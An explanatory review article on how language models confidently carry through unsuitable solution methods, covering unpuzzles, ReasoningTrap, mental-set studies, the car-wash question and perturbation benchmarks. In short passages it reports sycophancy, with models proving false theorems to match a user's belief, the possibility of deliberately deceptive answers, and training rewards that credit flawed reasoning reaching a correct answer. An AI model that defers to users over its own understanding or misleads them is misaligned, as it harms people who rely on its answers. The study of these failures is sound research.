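# Confident Elaboration of Wrong Solution Methods in Language Model Reasoning

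## What it means to elaborate a wrong method with confidence

Large language models sometimes go wrong on problems in mathematics, logic and programming by applying a sophisticated method that does not suit the problem, carrying it through many steps and presenting the outcome as settled. The result looks like a careful solution, so a reader who cannot judge the method gets little warning from the prose. The final answer may not reveal the error either, since a bad argument sometimes reaches a correct answer.

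### The chameleon puzzle

In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They cannot, and the proof uses an invariant, a quantity that no permitted move changes. When divided by 3, the counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting takes one away from two of the counts and adds two to the third. Adding two changes a remainder in the same way as taking one away, so all three remainders go down by one (with 0 wrapping round to 2), and remainders that start out different stay different. On an island of one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and would have equal remainders, so no sequence of meetings can lead there.

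Changing the 13 to 15 gives 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. The answer is now plainly yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after fifteen meetings all 47 are maroon. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) call this an unpuzzle, meaning a famous problem with a small change that makes its answer obvious. They gave this one to o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and designed for long step-by-step reasoning.

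o1 answered with what it called a "succinct" invariant argument. It wrote P and Y for the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons and took S to be the remainder of P + 2Y on division by 3. It went through the three kinds of meeting and found that none of them changes S. At the start P + 2Y is 45, so S is 0. With 47 purple chameleons S would be 2, with 47 yellow ones it would be 1, and with 47 maroon ones it would be 0. Only maroon matches the starting value, and so, o1 concluded, yes, the chameleons can all turn maroon.

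The arithmetic and the "yes" are both correct, but the argument shows only that if the island ever becomes one colour, that colour will be maroon. It does not show that the island ever becomes one colour. Suppose the island has just three chameleons, all purple. S is 0, and it would also be 0 if all three were maroon, so the invariant does not rule out their becoming maroon. Yet they will stay purple, because chameleons change only when two of different colours meet. An invariant can rule out an outcome, but failing to rule it out does not show that some series of moves reaches it. (In this game the remainders are enough to decide the question whenever at least two colours are present, but proving that requires describing the meetings, and o1 described none.) Malek and colleagues mark the answer as correct and the solution as incorrect.

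Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used the same kind of argument on the same easy version and got "no". It observed that the three remainders always add up to 2 modulo 3, which is true simply because there are always 47 chameleons. It then gave the all-purple island remainders of 1, 0 and 0 and declared that outcome impossible, but the 1 should have been a 2, because 47 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. It made the same mistake for yellow and maroon. With the mistake corrected, the argument doesn't rule out any of the three outcomes, so it leaves the question unanswered.

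Both models are old by now, but newer models show the same pattern. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with their thinking modes off, riddles with the trick removed. Average accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 84.9% on the genuine riddles.

### How a model comes to write such an answer

Developers build a model like o1 in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and adjust the strengths of its internal connections, in many cases so that it gets better at predicting each word from the words before it. The resulting base model approximates the distribution of its training text, assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a given opening. The chameleon puzzle and its solution are common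 on the web, so the training text very likely includes both.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers at first obtained it with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". The model bases each new word on all the text so far, so a useful intermediate result can improve what comes after it. An unsuitable method, once written down, also becomes part of the text that the model builds on.

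Reasoning models write long chains of thought because a further stage of training favours them. That stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. In mathematics the reward can be automatic, since a program can compare the final answer with a known one. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report of a Chinese company on its own reasoning model, set out the procedure in detail. For each training question the model writes 16 attempts. A program scores each one for its final answer and for keeping to the required layout. The training algorithm then compares every attempt with its siblings, by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward r and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

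advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the layout and 4 of them reach the right answer. Those 4 get an advantage of about 1.7, and the other 12 get about −0.6. Training then makes outputs like the 4 more likely and outputs like the 12 less likely. The calculation does not use the intermediate steps, so a sound proof and a flawed one that reach the same correct answer get the same advantage. Under this rule, o1's "yes" about the chameleons would have earned full marks for accuracy.

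The procedure is still effective. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate, yet its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought also grew steadily longer.

Percentages like these are averages over repeated attempts. A model normally picks each word partly at random, according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Researchers therefore put each question to the model k times and record the share of correct answers, a measure they call pass@1. DeepSeek-AI used 64 runs per question for its final AIME results, so a question with 48 correct runs would score 0.75. o1's chameleon answer is a single run, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often. Like the training reward, pass@1 scores only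 the final answer, so it would count o1's unproved "yes" as a success.

### Three conditions

The chameleon case suggests a definition. A model elaborates a wrong method with confidence when it develops at length a method that does not fit the problem as stated, and expresses no doubt, even though it could have used a plain solution or admitted difficulty.

A method fits a problem if the argument would establish the answer once every slip was repaired. o1's argument needs no repairs and still does not establish the answer. Gemini's needs one, which removes its conclusion without supplying another. The definition applies whether or not the final answer is correct, so it includes o1's solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) uses "fortuitous correctness" for reasoning steps in which a flawed premise happens to yield a correct conclusion, and it counts premises that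 are true but too weak to support what follows as flawed. o1's last step is of that kind. The paper's main term, "phantom recall", covers models that confidently reproduce a memorised solution after the puzzle has changed. It is narrower than the definition given here, since a method can be unsuitable without coming from memory.

"At length" has no set word count. It seems more useful to ask how much of the written work depends on the wrong method. A bare wrong answer includes no such work, but in o1's case nearly everything depends on the method: the definition of S, the check of three kinds of meeting, the starting value and the values for three possible endings.

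The condition about doubt concerns wording, and a plain statement without a hedge is enough to meet it. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put factual questions to five openly downloadable models and sorted the answers into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified (words like "likely", as well as every plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge and only 2.1% were assertive, so the typical unflagged error is an ordinary declarative sentence. These figures come from short questions, with the models' reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and may not carry over to long mathematical solutions. Sorting answers by wording is also less clear-cut than it may seem, since the two raters agreed only moderately until they reread their definitions and scored the wording again.

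A reasoning model can express doubt in its chain of thought but leave it out of its answer. During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. A model that writes "wait" and then drops an unsuitable method avoids the failure. If it keeps the method and gives an unhedged answer, a reader who sees only that answer gets no warning, so doubt counts only if the answer expresses it.

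The clause about availability matters most for very hard problems. An open question in mathematics may have no plain solution, but a model can always write that it has no proof.

### Borderline cases

Some errors are slips in carrying out the right method. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps has only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without one, even if it chose the right approach. Malek and colleagues found this kind of failure in tasks that are tedious rather than difficult. o1 could count several words at once in short passages almost without error, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the passages became long enough. Counting was the right method, and correcting the slips would give the right answer, so this failure falls outside the definition even if the model reports its total with full confidence.

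Invented facts lie outside it for another reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper defines such hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The model gave the dates confidently, but it did not elaborate on them, and there was no method behind them that could be right or wrong for the question. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish hallucination from what they call reasoning rigidity, a model's habit of overriding conditions it has read correctly in favour of a familiar method.

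Agreement with a user's mistake, usually called sycophancy, is harder to separate. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) studied it by altering competition theorems until they were false and asking models to prove them. A model that responds with a long, unhedged proof meets all three conditions, so the difference, if there is one, lies in the cause. To tell deference from sincere error, Petrov and colleagues also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to disprove the false statements, and it did so correctly in the vast majority of cases. They infer that a model which still attempts the proof is following the user's belief over its own understanding. This is suggestive, but a request to disprove a statement reveals that it is false. The test shows that the model could find the flaw when told to look for one, but without that hint it might have sincerely missed it. The chameleon question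 is a cleaner case because it only asks whether something is possible, and the user asserts nothing that the model could defer to.

A deliberately deceptive answer could look exactly the same as a sincere mistake. In deception, what the model states conflicts with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for that conflict directly, because many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy, or whether the model's beliefs are true. Sincerely applying a wrong method is a failure of accuracy. o1's answer is most naturally read as an error, since nothing in it suggests that the model held back a better solution, and the prompt gave no reason to mislead. However, the text of an answer cannot always show whether it is deceptive, so a definition based on the text will include some deceptive answers.

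A long solution may also be perfectly sound. Add to o1's answer the sentence "let each purple chameleon meet a yellow one" and it becomes a complete proof, with a needless detour through remainders. The detour would still count as what Malek and colleagues call context corruption, meaning erroneous or superfluous material carried over from the original puzzle. Their term takes in wasted effort as well as bad argument, and is wider than the failure defined here. (They reserve "delirium" for the extreme case, a wrong answer whose solution reproduces the original puzzle's almost exactly.)

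Finally, a model may offer a wrong method tentatively, which falls outside the definition. If o1 had written that the puzzle resembles a famous one, that it would try the famous argument, and that the argument might only rule colours out, the mathematics would have been no better, but the reader would have known what to check. Such tentative answers seem to be uncommon. When Sadi and colleagues removed the person or thing being asked about from their questions, the models still answered about two thirds of the time, and only 27 of those 471 answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption before going on.

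## Carrying over the method of a familiar problem

The chameleon answers resemble a human habit that psychologists call a mental set, or Einstellung. A problem template is a familiar type of problem together with the method that usually solves it. People who have used one template several times in a row tend to keep using it even when it no longer fits the problem.

### Water jars and the captain's age

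Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942. He asked people to imagine measuring out a quantity of water with three jars. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues, 2023) gives two sample problems. In the first, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-litre jar, pour off 21 litres, and then pour off 3 litres twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems of this kind, Luchins gave his volunteers others that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 litres and a target of 18, the same method works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), but so does 15 + 3. The volunteers used the longer method more often than the shorter one.

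They still got their 18 litres, so the habit made them do extra work but didn't make their answer wrong. If the target were 12 litres, the recipe would still produce 18, and only 15 − 3 would give the right answer. A language model that elaborates a wrong method fails in this second way, which is worse than the failure in the standard jar problem.

A classroom question that became well known in France around 1980 comes closer. A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain? Many primary-school children add the numbers and answer 36. They do this without a run of practice problems just beforehand, apparently because they have spent years on exercises in which every number matters and every question has an answer.

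Models show little sign of getting stuck on a method used earlier in a session. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested for this with sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the repeated 7 offers a shortcut. Before some of these they placed sums with no shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?. If the models had got stuck on the method for the earlier sums, their scores should have dropped. GPT-4o instead improved from two correct out of six to four, and only the smallest of the three models did worse, falling from one to none. Six items are far too few to settle the matter, but this limited evidence suggests that earlier examples help.

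The captain's-age habit is the better comparison because it comes from long schooling. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so a habit in the weights must come from training. Fascendini and colleagues found some evidence of this with their riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a famous riddle and asked for the rest, and the models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less often they solved its altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most accuracy between the original riddles and the altered ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least.

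The models tended to find a trick in questions that had none, but the 100 adults given the riddles in the same study tended to take questions literally even when there was a trick. The adults got 80.5% of the altered versions right and only 50.5% of the genuine ones. The term "mental set" describes the models' behaviour, but the mechanism behind it may not be the same as in people.

### How ReasoningTrap was built

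Jang and colleagues released ReasoningTrap, the most detailed test of this behaviour, in May 2025. It consists of 84 altered competition problems, 34 from the AIME and 50 from the standard MATH500 collection, and 80 altered puzzles. They wanted to know whether reasoning models are more prone to reasoning rigidity than their non-thinking counterparts.

GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each mathematics problem. Each variant added an unusual condition that had to change both the solution method and the answer, so changing a number alone was not enough. A second model, o3-mini, then solved each variant and checked that it was consistent, solvable and truly different from the original. In one original problem, two sprinters run six races, the winner of each race is more likely to win the next, and the task is to find the probability that one of them wins exactly five. In the variant, they run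 a single race and the winner is given, so the probability that he wins one race out of one is 1.

The puzzles are similar in spirit to the unpuzzles. One changes the paradox of the full hotel with infinitely many rooms into a puzzle about an infinite car park that is only partly full. When a new car arrives, the attendant should send it to an empty space and doesn't need the famous trick of moving every car along by one.

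Jang and colleagues scored the answers with pass@1, usually over 16 samples per question, but they also wanted to set aside cases in which a model had simply misread the problem. They therefore gave the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought to GPT-4o-mini, along with the question and a reference solution, and asked whether the reasoning contained steps like those in the reference. The share that passed is the perception score. Their main measure, p-pass@1, then counts only the samples that passed:

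p-pass@1 = (correct samples that passed the perception check) / (all samples that passed it)

A low p-pass@1 is meant to show that a model took in the conditions and still went wrong.

The contamination ratio measures how much of the reasoning belongs to the old problem. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, processes each paragraph of the chain of thought. A paragraph counts as contaminated if it lies closer to the solution of the original problem than to the solution of the altered one:

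contamination ratio = (contaminated paragraphs) / (all paragraphs)

Contamination made little difference to p-pass@1 up to a ratio of about 40%, but accuracy dropped steeply beyond that. In samples that ended in a wrong answer, contamination also increased as the reasoning went on. A model can apparently start following the familiar solution and still return to the problem it was given, but the longer it follows that solution, the less likely it is to return. This is a correlation, however. A model that has already gone wrong for some other reason may fall back on familiar text, which would produce the same ratio.

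### Three ways of losing a condition

Fibonacci's rabbit problem asks how many pairs a field will hold after a year if every mature pair breeds each month. ReasoningTrap makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the number never grows. Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in which a model can disregard such a condition.

Under input distrust, the model treats the phrase as a typing error or a mistranslation, ignores the condition and returns to the Fibonacci sequence. Under interpretation overload, it keeps the condition but tries one reading after another, such as that only the first pair is infertile, and switches between them until it loses the plain reading. Under partial instruction attention, it acts on one part of the prompt, typically the last or most striking, and neglects the rest. A prompt that describes its puzzle as "not a Tower of Hanoi" invites this error because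 the famous name is more striking than the "not" before it and is associated with a well-known recursive solution.

A model can sometimes reasonably suspect a mistake in the question. People do mistype questions, and someone who asks how many infertile rabbits there will be after a year may well have copied the problem wrongly. A sensible reply would answer the question as written and mention the suspicion. If a model instead answers the famous version and tells the reader so, the answer is still wrong by ReasoningTrap's key, but it differs from the failure defined earlier, in which the model doesn't mention its doubt. Exact matching of final answers cannot distinguish the two cases, so the error rates include some answers that would have warned their readers.

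### What thinking did to the scores

The differences were largest on the puzzles. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent without and with long reasoning, for all samples and for those that passed the perception check.

| Models compared by Jang and colleagues | All samples | Samples that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 67.7 → 37.2 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 64.5 → 38.0 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
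| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 73.3 → 52.8 | 80.0 → 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 65.9 → 65.6 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.0 → 50.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | 58.6 → 29.5 | 63.6 → 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 30.2 → 38.4 | 40.9 → 39.1 |

The first four rows are the most informative because each compares a single model with extended thinking on and off. With it on, two of these models lost more than 25 points, Claude lost about 20, and Gemini's score hardly changed. The ChatGPT-4o row compares different products, which may differ in size and many other ways. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat the model it was built from on all samples, but the advantage disappears in the right-hand column.

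Scores on the altered mathematics were also mostly lower with thinking, but the evidence is weaker. Qwen3-235B fell from 42.7% to 20.8% on the AIME variants and from 53.5% to 23.3% on the MATH500 variants, and Qwen3-32B also fell clearly on both. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, the reported margins of error overlap on both sets. Claude's scores on the AIME variants, 50.7% and 46.7%, each have a margin of almost 8 points. Overlapping margins do not rule out an effect, especially since both versions of each model answered the same questions, but the claim that thinking harms performance on altered mathematics depends heavily on the Qwen3 family.

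The perception check is also a loose test of whether a model understood the conditions, because it passes any chain of thought with a step that resembles one in the reference solution. OpenAI hides o4-mini's full reasoning, so the judge presumably received only what the model displayed. This would explain why 39.8% of o4-mini's puzzle samples passed, against about 97% for DeepSeek R1. The published rates imply that roughly a quarter of o4-mini's correct puzzle answers came from samples that the judge had failed.

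Restricting the count to samples that passed the perception check can also change which model looks better, as it did for QwQ-32B and for Sky-T1, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B. Sky-T1 scored 52.2% on the AIME variants against Qwen2.5-32B's 45.8%, but it fell behind on p-pass@1, the restricted score, by 56.6% to 59.1%. Sky-T1 had passed the perception check more often, 86.8% to 75.6%. If the additional samples came from harder problems, they would lower its p-pass@1 without any increase in rigidity. The unrestricted score is the relevant one for a user who wants to know whether the answer is right.

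### Faults in the answer key

Jang and colleagues print six of the altered mathematics problems as samples, and three have faulty answers. In one of the three, the task is to find all real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The printed answer is x = 3 or x = −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is a solution.

Another assigns the digits 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, requires a to f to be consecutive integers, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The printed solution uses 2 to 7 for the first six letters and gets 1/36. Using 1 to 6 instead gives (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) = 6/504 = 1/84, which is smaller. The third fault is in a problem that asks for the least possible value of a + b when b may be any real number greater than 1. No least value exists, since b can always be closer to 1.

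A careful model would lose marks on all three. These mistakes do not necessarily cancel out when a model is compared with its non-thinking counterpart, because noticing that −1 is not allowed may require longer reasoning. Six samples are too few to establish how common such faults are in the full set. But *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) also filtered ReasoningTrap before reusing it, removing near-duplicates and items whose answers were ambiguous or ill-defined, and kept 52 of the mathematics problems and 33 of the puzzles.

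Reasoning models still missed many altered problems after the doubtful items were removed. On the reduced set, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model newer than those in the original study, scored 56.5% on the mathematics and 73.3% on the puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs scored 48.1% and 40.0%. These results do not show that reasoning lowered accuracy, since Lee and colleagues did not run non-thinking versions for comparison.

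Other work supports the broader idea that long reasoning can make models less reliable at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* reports that chain-of-thought prompting lowered instruction-following accuracy across more than 20 models, which sometimes neglected simple constraints or added unnecessary content. Fu, Li and colleagues found in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that models that reason better about mathematics often follow users' directions less well. These findings support the ReasoningTrap results only indirectly, because an instruction about the form of an answer is different from a condition that changes the problem.

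### Attempts at a remedy

If long reasoning lets a model drift back to the familiar problem, stopping it early might help. Jang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B. Once the chain of thought reached a set length, they inserted a statement, written in the model's own voice, that time was limited and it had to give the solution now. With a limit of 2,000 tokens (word fragments), accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals.

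On an even mix of altered and original problems, the limit would therefore lower accuracy from about 51% to 40%. To benefit from the limit, whoever sets it would have to know in advance which kind of problem was coming. The gain on altered problems may also have a simpler explanation than the model escaping a habit, since many of these problems are short and a model that has to stop early loses little accuracy on them.

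Two further results suggest that length itself is not the problem. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o4-mini from low to high, its score rose from 26.5% to 38.5% on the MATH500 variants and from 19.1% to 22.8% on the AIME variants. Lee and colleagues cut reasoning short more selectively, stopping it at a sudden jump in the model's internal state if the model gave its next token a probability above 0.9. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the altered mathematics fell from 48.1% to 33.1%. The reasoning at those points was often wrong or unfinished, despite the model's high confidence in its next token.

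Redirecting the reasoning worked somewhat better than stopping it. When the model's internal state reversed direction sharply, Lee and colleagues inserted an instruction to check whether the new direction was "valid and grounded in the text". When the state seemed to be looping, they inserted a suggestion to take a simpler view of the problem. This raised the same model's score from 48.1% to 54.6% and Qwen3-4B's from 56.5% to 58.9%, though the second gain is smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

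Adding a warning to the prompt is an even easier remedy. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as given. The best of their three wordings raised accuracy on the AIME variants from 29.6% to 42.7%, which suggests that some of the failures came from the model treating the question as mistaken. The researchers stress that the rigid behaviour persisted, and more than half of the answers were still wrong. They also stress that some wordings harmed performance on the original problems, but the worst lowered accuracy there by only about 3 points, well within the margin of error, and the best did no harm (75.7% with the warning against 72.8% without).

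### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a one-line question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most models recommended walking. Their answers followed the familiar template of advice about short trips and often included tidy reasons about fuel and exercise.

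People make this mistake too. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by Wunderlich for the AI company Opper, reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" when given the two options. Only 11 of the 53 models did so on a single try, and only five did so ten times out of ten. Reasoning helped at least one model. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, whereas the Qwen3 models did worse with reasoning on ReasoningTrap.

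In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that even the answer "drive" may be a habit, because driving is the safe reply to walk-or-drive questions. They tested seven openly downloadable models at different distances, comparing a trip to a car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where the car does not matter. A model that accounted for the need for the car should answer "drive" to the car wash question at any distance. In all seven, the preference for walking instead weakened with distance along a similar curve for both trips, and the need for the car only shifted the curve. Six of the models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, but its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

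Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mistakenly carried over the requirement in 12% to 39% of the edited cases, compared with about 10% for human raters.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% by making it set out the situation and the task before choosing an action. The test had no version in which walking was correct, so the gain could reflect either better reasoning or a new preference for driving. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four models and scored both halves of each pair. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement, and it was small.

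Models often have the knowledge that they fail to use. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that each contain an impossible task, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve models, declining the task and explaining why in 54.8% of cases. The researchers picked items that had already made a model fail, so this figure doesn't show how models perform in ordinary use. GLM-5.1 still carried out the task in 86.2% of the cases where it had noticed the problem. When the researchers took some of the failed requests and removed the task around the impossible step, the models could often state the fact they had ignored.

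## What altered problems show, and what they cannot

ReasoningTrap, the altered riddles and the car-wash questions all rest on the inference that a model which solves a familiar problem but fails a changed version has carried over the old method. This inference is often right, but accuracy can also fall for other reasons. The new version may be harder, or its wording may allow a second reading. The model may also have seen the original problem and its answer in training (training-data leakage). In that case, its score on the original was inflated, and the drop only removes that advantage. Each explanation needs its own control, and which ones matter depends on how the researchers changed the problem.

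### Five kinds of change

One example is a probability problem from *MATH-Perturb*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025). Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. What is the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 possible trios. Ten of them are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

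The table lists five ways of altering this problem. Huang and colleagues wrote the hard perturbation, and the other four examples are illustrations.

| Kind of change | Example | Does the old method still work? | What else could lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Twelve people sit at the table | Yes | Longer arithmetic, lost familiarity |
| An irrelevant fact | Four of the ten wear glasses | Yes | The fact may seem to matter |
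| Hard perturbation | The three speak in a set order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third | No | The new problem is harder |
| Trivialised puzzle | Only three people sit at the table | No | The question looks like a mistake |
| Same logic, new wording | Ten beads form a ring, and a jeweller paints three at random | Yes | Lost familiarity, unclear wording |

With only three people at the table, the answer is 1. The old method counts one consecutive trio for each possible middle person, so it would count three trios when only one exists and give a probability of 3.

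New numbers, irrelevant facts and new wording leave the original method valid, so they test a model's robustness and cannot show whether it uses a method where it does not fit. Hard perturbations and trivialised puzzles can show this, because the original method no longer works on them. However, a hard perturbation usually makes the problem more difficult, so a model may fail because it lacks the skill to solve it. A trivialised puzzle is easy to solve, but it is an odd question, and a model may interpret it as a mistaken statement of the famous version.

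### Changes that leave the method valid

Tests of this kind became well known through GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark that turns 100 school word problems into templates. Adding a single clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy there by up to 65%, as Golsefid (2026) notes in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. That paper tests newer models on altered versions of the same 100 problems, and its scores on altered problems give more weight to heavier alterations. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.0% on the originals and 96.6% with irrelevant sentences added, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% and 94.7%. Rewording, misspellings and new formatting lowered either model's score by less than three points. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, fell from 89.3% to 68.3% with irrelevant sentences added.

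The stronger models may no longer have this weakness, but a better disguised distraction might still mislead them. Golsefid's added sentences were on topic but irrelevant to the question, whereas GSM-Symbolic's clauses appeared relevant.

Changing only the numbers in a very easy question can make a model fail. Suppose Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother. How many sisters does her brother have? He has five, because Alice is his sister too. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of models on four versions of this question that differed only in the numbers of brothers and sisters. Across 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 almost never solved the one above, but it almost always solved the one in which Alice has 4 brothers and 1 sister.

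The researchers then checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the same family but asked how many girls there are in total, which takes the same sum. Even models that had never solved the original question, such as Command R+, got the answer right nearly every time. The models did equally well when asked for the number of Alice's siblings or the number of brothers that Alice's sister has. These controls rule out weak arithmetic and a failure to realise that Alice is a girl, but they do not test the step of looking at the family from the brother's side.

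Many of the wrong answers looked like the failure defined earlier, with persuasive explanations in a confident tone. Repeating the number of sisters given in the question, which works in many easier exercises, would fail on all four versions. GPT-4's results varied sharply between versions, so it was not always doing this. The particular numbers affected which solution it wrote, although the correct method never changed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the models' reasoning is unsteady, but weaker evidence that they borrowed a method from other problems.

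The journal version of the study, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), adds that reasoning models do clearly better than conventional ones on these questions. But the accuracy of reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, still varies strongly between equivalent versions of a question.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, went further and scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 mechanical ways, such as reversing the word order, mixing two problems letter by letter, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. For nearly all of these changes, the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models did much worse, with average losses of 47% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and 53% for the small Nemotron-7B. Mixing the letters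 of two problems reduced Qwen3's accuracy to zero.

Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Accuracy scores alone don't distinguish these refusals from failed reasoning. Some of the open models' losses may also have a cause other than failed reasoning, since answers that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

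GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest frontier models in these studies. Their small losses are good evidence that they can cope with strange text, but show little about borrowed methods, because the usual solution to an AIME problem is still correct once a model has unscrambled the text, and a model that remembers that solution can write it down.

Results for small open models are mixed. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) studied a competition whose entrants predict whether a model that answers a problem correctly will still do so after the problem is rewritten. In the organisers' olympiad sample, surface changes such as rewording broke a correct answer in at most 10% of cases, while an added contradiction did so in 43%. These estimates rest on only seven problems. On problems from the easier MATH collection, rewrites labelled "domain" cut a small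 DeepSeek model's accuracy by at least 25 points in 86% of cases, even though they left the correct answer unchanged.

The choice of problems may matter more than the choice of model. When two of the competition's four small open models each had a verdict of "robust" or "fragile" on the same olympiad problem, the verdicts agreed in all 20 pairs. Familiarity had no consistent effect. Problems with more predictable wording tended to be fragile in the olympiad set but robust in MATH.

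### Changes that break the method

For MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem. The simple perturbation changes the answer but keeps the method, while the hard perturbation makes a similarly small edit after which the original method no longer works. A second annotator checked each variant. The team also rechecked every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key, so errors in the key are less likely to count against o1-mini than against the other models.

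The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Originals | Simple perturbations | Hard perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The simple perturbations in the middle column control for lost familiarity. Results for MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, show why this control is needed. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the problems from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their simple perturbations. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple perturbations. Since the simple perturbations kept the same solution method, the 25-point difference on training problems must have come mostly from having memorised particular questions.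 o1-mini did as well on the simple perturbations as on the originals, so leaked answers cannot explain its drop on the hard perturbations.

The lower accuracy on the hard perturbations might also be due to greater difficulty, because they require more advanced mathematics by design. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model used the old method or looked for a new one and failed. Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the wrong solutions.

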